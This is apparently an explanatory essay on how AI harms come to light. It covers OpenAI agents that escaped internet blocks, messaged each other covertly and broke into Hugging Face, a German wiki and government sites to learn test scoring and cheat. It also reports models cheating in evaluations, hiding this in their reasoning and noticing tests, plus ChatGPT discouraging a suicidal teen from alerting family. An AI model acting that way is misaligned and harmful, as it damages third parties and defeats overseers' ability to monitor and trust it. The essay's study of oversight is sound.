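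On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police have confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

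Developers have good reasons to set a higher threshold for calling the police than for banning an account. A mistaken ban takes away someone's access to a chatbot, while a mistaken referral may bring armed officers to their door. The base-rate problem is also worse for referrals than for flags, because a classifier only has to recognise violent text. Deciding on a referral requires predicting whether the writer will act, and very few people who write about violence go on to commit it.

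However, imminence is a poor test for this purpose. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June 2025 that nothing was imminent. A rule that requires an imminent plan is of little use if the company closes the account at earlier signs, because it can then no longer see what the user writes.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police announced her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI then gave the police that account too. Its systems for stopping banned users from returning had failed, and it needed her name from the police to link the account to her.

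On 26 February OpenAI said that its changed rules would have led it to refer the original messages to the police. It promised further steps to address concerns that Canada's federal government had raised that week, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. A lower threshold will lead to referrals of more dangerous people but also more harmless ones, and the police will need enough staff to tell them apart.

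Who made the decision in 2025 remains in dispute. The suits that Bond describes blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, and OpenAI denies their claims. British Columbia's suit, filed in San Francisco on 21 September, alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The company's decision left the police no chance to try, but nobody can know whether a call would have worked, because that depends on what the police would have done with the warning and whether its effect would have lasted eight months.

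### What developers cannot see

Developers have no logs from models that people run on their own computers, which also limits what a ban can achieve. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, it cut off the engineering help but did not stop the surveillance. The Yemeni weapons group had also built simulation software that worked without Claude.

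Some customers use services that keep no record of their conversations, usually because those conversations are confidential. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but an investigator has no history to search afterwards. After the chikungunya case, Anthropic argued that offering advanced biological capabilities safely requires at least some data retention, along with checks on who the users are and where they work. Both measures would help investigators, as would the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for incidents involving AI agents. But every stored conversation is a privacy risk, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names does not fully protect users' privacy.

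Much of the harm also happens outside the developer's own platform. Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign being planned, often before any social media company can, but once the campaign goes live, it relies on public reporting and data from other companies to learn whether anyone believed the propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users seldom confine themselves to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Each developer may then see only a part of the activity that looks harmless by itself. The Kenyan case was discovered on Claude because OpenAI shared what it knew.

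Automatic monitoring misses many problems even inside a company's own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study covered problems with the services, so the percentage does not apply directly to misuse by customers. But those operators were watching their own equipment, and a developer is in a weaker position when the only sign of harm is outside its systems, such as an empty bank account or a frightened family.

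Systems built to monitor customers do not automatically cover AI agents that the developer runs itself, which became a pressing problem with OpenAI's agent incidents in 2026. They don't cover the developer's managers at all. A classifier can flag a threat in a chat, but it doesn't monitor how executives decide to respond. According to Bot Mutiny, British Columbia's lawsuit claims that OpenAI's leaders overruled their safety staff, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

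## Who noticed the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

During training and testing in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and took over a little-used German wiki. They also broke into an Australian government website and probed several American ones. Nobody had asked them to do any of this. OpenAI runs its internal agents without many of the safeguards it puts on its products.

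### The Hugging Face intrusion

The incidents began in May, when some agents in training needed files from the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. They started leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. By late June, agents were doing the same during ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can break into software. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

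| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message on the improvised board |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym agents and their board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package store |
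| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert tells OpenAI of suspicious activity on its own systems |
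| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face dates the intrusion from 9 July, two days earlier than OpenAI does. This is probably because the agents began storing tools and credentials in somebody's account on another online service on 9 July, and Hugging Face found that account in its own investigation. The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July.

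Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, at most five days after it began. OpenAI's alert came three days later and was about agents attacking OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI's staff connected those attacks to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

OpenAI announced its role the next day. The announcement is weak evidence of how willing OpenAI is to disclose its failures, because Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Hugging Face had already published news of the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

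OpenAI's staff noticed the agents misbehaving three times before the break-in, about 46, 14 and 6 days ahead. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were still unaware of the board and its significance when the company dealt with the outage a week later. OpenAI rebuilt the package store, told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed testing.

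OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which uses AI to examine agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. An alert would also not have been enough on 27 June, when people looked into the activity and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which addresses this failure more directly.

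California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's own chronology could help the state because it shows that staff saw agents get onto the internet without permission about six weeks before the break-in.

### Six days inside OpenAI

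OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their task.

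The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned whether this set was complete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. The investigators checked these by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few outsiders have enough access to an AI company's records to make such a check.

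Many transcripts were millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) long, far more than three people could read. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

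OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the incidents in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of the affair, and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The study therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but it cannot show why staff let the test continue on 27 June or what other incidents they knew about.

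OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they acknowledge that some of their drafting and editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

Critics objected to the arrangement. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, as saying that METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, compared the study to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. The extra visits eased the shortage of time, but the narrow scope was a more serious problem,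 as became clear nine days after the investigators published.

### The German wiki

On 4 September four researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a mostly dormant German website for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents had been working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to swap answers and tips on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale; Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who became an AI researcher; Spencer Kitts; and Thomas Larsen. Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Reuters that they had found the edits in late August (Reuters story in CP24, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026).

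The Hugging Face attack had prompted them to look for other traces of AI agents on the internet. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent could write to if it were only allowed to read pages. Kimi's answer included early wikis and named the software that DseWiki appears to use.

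The edits on DseWiki came faster than people could make them and covered the sort of technical questions AI companies use in tests. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone could have chosen such a name, but the site's logs also linked the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it.

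A moderator of the wiki was the first to notice the edits. Agents started posting there on 24 May, and on 2 June the moderator began removing the pages as spam. The public did not learn that the spam came from OpenAI's agents for another 94 days.

OpenAI probably knew about the wiki before the researchers did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face affair. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of such activity, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted.

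The site's logs suggest that OpenAI noticed the agents earlier. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, after visitors linked to OpenAI had come to the site, and the researchers think OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. However, the agents may have finished their tasks, and another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July. If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki 74 days before the public did, and more than a month before OpenAI agreed the scope of the outside investigation.

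OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged anyone from investigating. It told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that attack. It also said it had disclosed relevant incidents. After the story appeared, OpenAI described the wiki as similar to cases it had already made public. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework. It did not say when it had learned of the wiki.

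Willison finds a cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. That is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI carefully planned to hide the incident. But a company can stay silent because its staff disagree about what to do, which would fit what the insiders told Reuters.

Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

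European officials may have learned of the wiki before the public did. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported in time without knowing when it discovered the wiki and when it sent the report. According to Nolan, no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

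### Government websites in Australia and the United States

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics site belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to government documents given to parliament and cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The team was reviewing what the company describes as billions of old training and test runs. It began this review after the Hugging Face attack, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports.

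On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

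Albanese's announcement came 96 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell Services Australia, and the government took the last 13 to announce it. Services Australia does not seem to have detected the intrusion before OpenAI's email.

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. It later explained that it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, it told Australian lawmakers that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

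It makes sense to wait for the full facts before publishing a report, but much less sense to wait before telling a victim about a security hole it needs to close. Services Australia's staff confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, so other attackers could probably have used it while OpenAI finished its investigation. In July, OpenAI had taken only a day to tell JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but OpenAI had nothing comparable for telling a government that an OpenAI agent had broken into its systems.

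The New York Times first reported that OpenAI agents had tried to get into websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the SEC over the summer. OpenAI confirmed the attempts on 25 September (Bacon, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*). CBS News reports that the agents obtained some data (*OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026).

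SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes Altman on an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents had used the internet during training and testing. OpenAI's review therefore probably found these incidents too, but it is unclear how long the company had known about them before the newspaper's report.

### Did outsiders find what OpenAI missed?

| Incident and start date | First detector | First to tell the public | Days from start to public disclosure | Days OpenAI knew before the public |
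|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI revealed its own role on 21 July | 5 for the break-in, 10 for OpenAI's role | 1 |
| German wiki, 24 May | A moderator, 2 June | The four researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 103 | Perhaps 74 |
| Australian Medicare site, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | 96 | At least 42 |
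| US government sites, summer | Probably OpenAI | New York Times, by 25 September | Unclear | Unclear |

Outsiders told the public first in all four cases, but they noticed first in only two, the Hugging Face break-in and the German wiki. OpenAI had already seen the behaviour that led to the break-in, however, and the wiki's moderator treated the edits as spam. In the Australian case, OpenAI found a breach that the victim had missed, but did not tell the victim for about a month. If the insiders and the researchers are right about the wiki, OpenAI kept quiet about that incident for longer.

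Better monitoring would have shortened the first part of the Australian delay, but OpenAI could have shortened the second part only by choosing to tell Services Australia earlier. A law requiring companies to warn victims promptly would help with the second part, provided the deadline runs from the day the company first has good reason to suspect a breach. If the deadline ran from the end of the investigation, OpenAI could have met it without telling Services Australia any sooner.

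Each disclosure also led people to find more incidents. Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's admission five days later prompted OpenAI to review its old records and Von Arx and her colleagues to search the internet. After they published what they found on the wiki, other volunteers kept discovering new sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

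Fortune (2026) reported that within five days of the wiki report, independent researchers had traced the agents to 12 more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, where agents had made nearly 30 edits between May and July. Another was a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which had received tens of thousands of requests from the agents. The evidence had been there for months, but few people had a reason to look. If OpenAI knew about the German wiki in June, disclosing it then would have let the owners of these sites check their records over the summer.

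Outsiders could find these traces because the agents had written on public pages. They could not have found the Medicare breach that way, since the best evidence was in OpenAI's records and on the agency's server. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing runs that had finished weeks earlier. An AI company that never reviewed its old runs would have fewer incidents to disclose, and would look safer than OpenAI even if its agents had behaved no better.

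## Researchers and testers outside the company

Von Arx and her colleagues did not need permission to find OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, because the agents had written on public pages. Answering most questions about AI models requires more access. To learn what a chatbot tells people in private, a researcher has to open an account and accept the company's terms. To test a model before its release, or without its safeguards, the researcher needs the company's consent.

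### Searching public data

Researchers who search public data start with material that already exists. They obtain a copy or a sample, decide what counts as a match, use software to look for matches, and have someone verify them before publishing.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) looked for real images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. Developers had used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, had already found that people could use such generators to make realistic images of child abuse.

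Nobody could look through five billion images, and most American institutions cannot legally view child abuse images even to verify them, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Thiel therefore relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes from known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, while a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA still matches if the picture has been resized or compressed. Thiel also searched for images that closely resembled others and used classifiers to find abuse images that were on no list. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the team reported its matches to the American clearing house for such material, and a Canadian child-protection centre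 confirmed them where it could.

Thiel found many hundreds of known abuse images, and new ones that outside organisations later verified. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the total at more than 1,000, in only a subset of the files. A thousand images among five billion is one in five million, so someone browsing at random would probably never see one. Thiel could find them because other organisations had already built the hash lists for a different purpose.

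LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had acknowledged in public chats that such images might be in their data, so Thiel confirmed what insiders already thought possible. According to Fortune (2023), the observatory also urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, and asked platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, but it could not force them to comply. Other people had already downloaded the list of links, and removing a link does not change a model already trained on the image.

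### Testing a public product

People who test a product usually have to provoke the behaviour they are studying. They open an account, write requests the product should refuse, vary the wording, repeat each request because the answers differ between attempts, and score the results. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outsiders have found in released models. Some safeguards failed in languages with little training data, and customers could remove others using a developer's own customisation service. Such tests show what a product can do, but rarely how often it does so for real users, whose conversations are private.

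Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. It has an account on the social network X, where people can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began sending it large numbers of requests to remove the clothes from pictures of women and children. They were in effect testing the product in public, so outsiders only had to count the results.

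| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

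*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes the last two counts. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The Times used one AI model to identify images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The share classified as sexual implies at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH, a group that studies online hate, classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised and extrapolated to a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

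The three shares differ mostly because the groups counted different things. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. That is about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's figure. For a random sample of that size, the sampling error in CCDH's 65% should be no more than one percentage point. The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is rougher because it is scaled up from only 101 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes by the software that classified the images could add to the error.

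None of these groups discovered the abuse. When AI Forensics published the first count on 5 January, women were already demanding on X that people delete the pictures. The counts showed how large the problem was and whether X's remedies worked. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January and later stopped its Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothes. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images with minimally dressed people was below 10% on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. X was less successful at removing old images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

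X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that these could produce images far more explicit than those from Grok's account on X. Because people use the website and app in private, outsiders could show that Grok would make such images there, but not how many it had made.

### When the terms forbid testing

Counting public posts can also get a group sued. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over data it collected from X for a study of hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok figures.

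AI companies have more control over their critics than social networks do, because most testers need an account. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work that exposes flaws, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Such suspensions came without refunds and could quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

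Researchers also risked lawsuits under two American laws, one against accessing computers without authorisation and one against bypassing the technology that protects copyrighted works. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI had already argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

It is unclear how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their work, which leaves out everyone who gave up. The people they spoke to said they chose less sensitive topics and shared serious flaws only with close contacts. Many worked on models they could download, such as Meta's Llama 2, so that no company could close their account. If that is typical, outside research concentrates on the products that are least risky for researchers to study, which may not be the most dangerous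 ones.

### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed published rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise these testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The proposal would not let the company be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's policies then did.

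The security objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. The proposal handles this well for lawsuits, because a court would judge what the person had done and would not protect someone who exploited a flaw they found. Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because a company's monitoring has to react at once and a tester's requests look just like misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits vet researchers, give them access keys that the company can trace, and take responsibility for any abuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar part in research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might accept only a few institutions and exclude critics, so they also propose an independent appeals process.

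Privacy is another concern, because a successful test may expose somebody else's data. The proposed rules would require the researcher to stop, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies of the data. The company would have to trust that the researcher had deleted them, but it would at least learn of the leak, which a researcher afraid of the consequences might not report.

However, a company cannot waive criminal law. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal pictures may commit a crime if it does. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But a lawyer at HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

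*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and others, proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept reports of other problems as well as security holes, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system would be useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted way of collecting near misses, and the system could also fill that gap.

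Companies have adopted only parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though the scope remained ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer offering comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Companies that do so commit to refrain from legal action against researchers and to support those sued by third parties. CyberScoop's report on the launch names no AI developer that had signed up, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control of their programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and decides what to commission from them. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish flaws but wants to coordinate the timing.

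### Testing with the company's consent

Outsiders can examine a model before its release only if the developer lets them. The two sides agree on terms, and the developer provides access, sometimes with safeguards switched off. The evaluators give the model tasks, study records of what it did, and write up the results, which the developer may review before publication.

In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this way on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR had hoped to find the limit of the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough.

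The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, discovered in July that AI agents it was testing had acted against real targets. The test was whether agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, and AISI ran it 122 times with several models. To see what an attacker might achieve, it gave the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

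AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and told the public seven days later, even though the incident happened under its own supervision. The public waited much longer to hear about OpenAI's breach of the Medicare site. AISI also paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access and introducing real-time monitoring. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do need containment as good as a developer's.

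Outsiders can also help a company find problems by asking for its records. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the fourth incident.

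Developers attach conditions when they consent to outside evaluation. METR (2026) discloses that it evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would not normally learn of one that a company had vetoed. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, though they expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. OpenAI likewise set the scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation.

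Governments have begun to ask for outside evaluation but do not fully guarantee it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks and to give those evaluators adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for models demonstrably as safe as an earlier one and for companies that cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and has officials check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

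In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it is only "morally binding". Companies' current practices also differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers.

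### Models that suspect a test

Even evaluators with good access can get misleading results, because cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking the computer that ran the test. AISI used another AI model to search the records for such attempts, and adjusted that model by comparing its verdicts with cases people had identified. Asking the models was unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and AISI did not have full access to that reasoning for two OpenAI models.

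A model may also behave better because it thinks it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

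Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during the company's own tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates how that awareness changed the choices, or even whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

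A model's belief that it is being tested could make it behave better or worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, which may have made it more willing to attack systems that were in fact real. The more familiar worry is that a model hides bad behaviour until after its release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, found them divided on whether staged scenarios provide meaningful evidence of how a model will behave. A developer still has reason to investigate if a model does something dangerous in a test, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety if the model knew it was being tested.

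## Users, victims, journalists and public authorities

People who use an AI system for their own purposes see how it behaves outside of tests. They rarely know what to look for, and one person usually can't tell whether a bad answer was a fluke or one of thousands. But if the harm is plain enough, the person affected or a relative may complain to the company, post about it or find a lawyer. A reporter may then hear of the case, and a regulator or legislator may read the story. The case goes no further if any of these people decides it isn't worth the trouble.

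### What families found in chat logs

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents got into his phone about a week later. His father told a Senate subcommittee in his *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025) that they were looking for bullying or trouble on social media, because they thought Adam used ChatGPT as a study tool. Instead they found months of conversations about suicide, in which ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from leaving a sign that his family might have noticed.

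"We only found out by chance," Raine told the senators. He said OpenAI calls neither parents nor the authorities in such cases. The family's lawyers argue in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden forever if the parents had not searched their son's devices. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, but it is hard to think who else would have revealed ChatGPT's role.

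The parents sued on 26 August, more than four months after the death. The New York Times and NBC News reported the lawsuit first, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025). After the coverage, OpenAI published a statement about where its systems "can fall short". The Senate hearing took place three weeks later, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, opened an inquiry into chatbot makers the same month.

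Other families made the same discovery the same way. Tech Justice Law, which sues AI companies on behalf of families, describes a mother who went through her daughter Alice's devices after Alice took her own life and was shocked to find long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. These parents could read the logs because they had the devices and could get into them.

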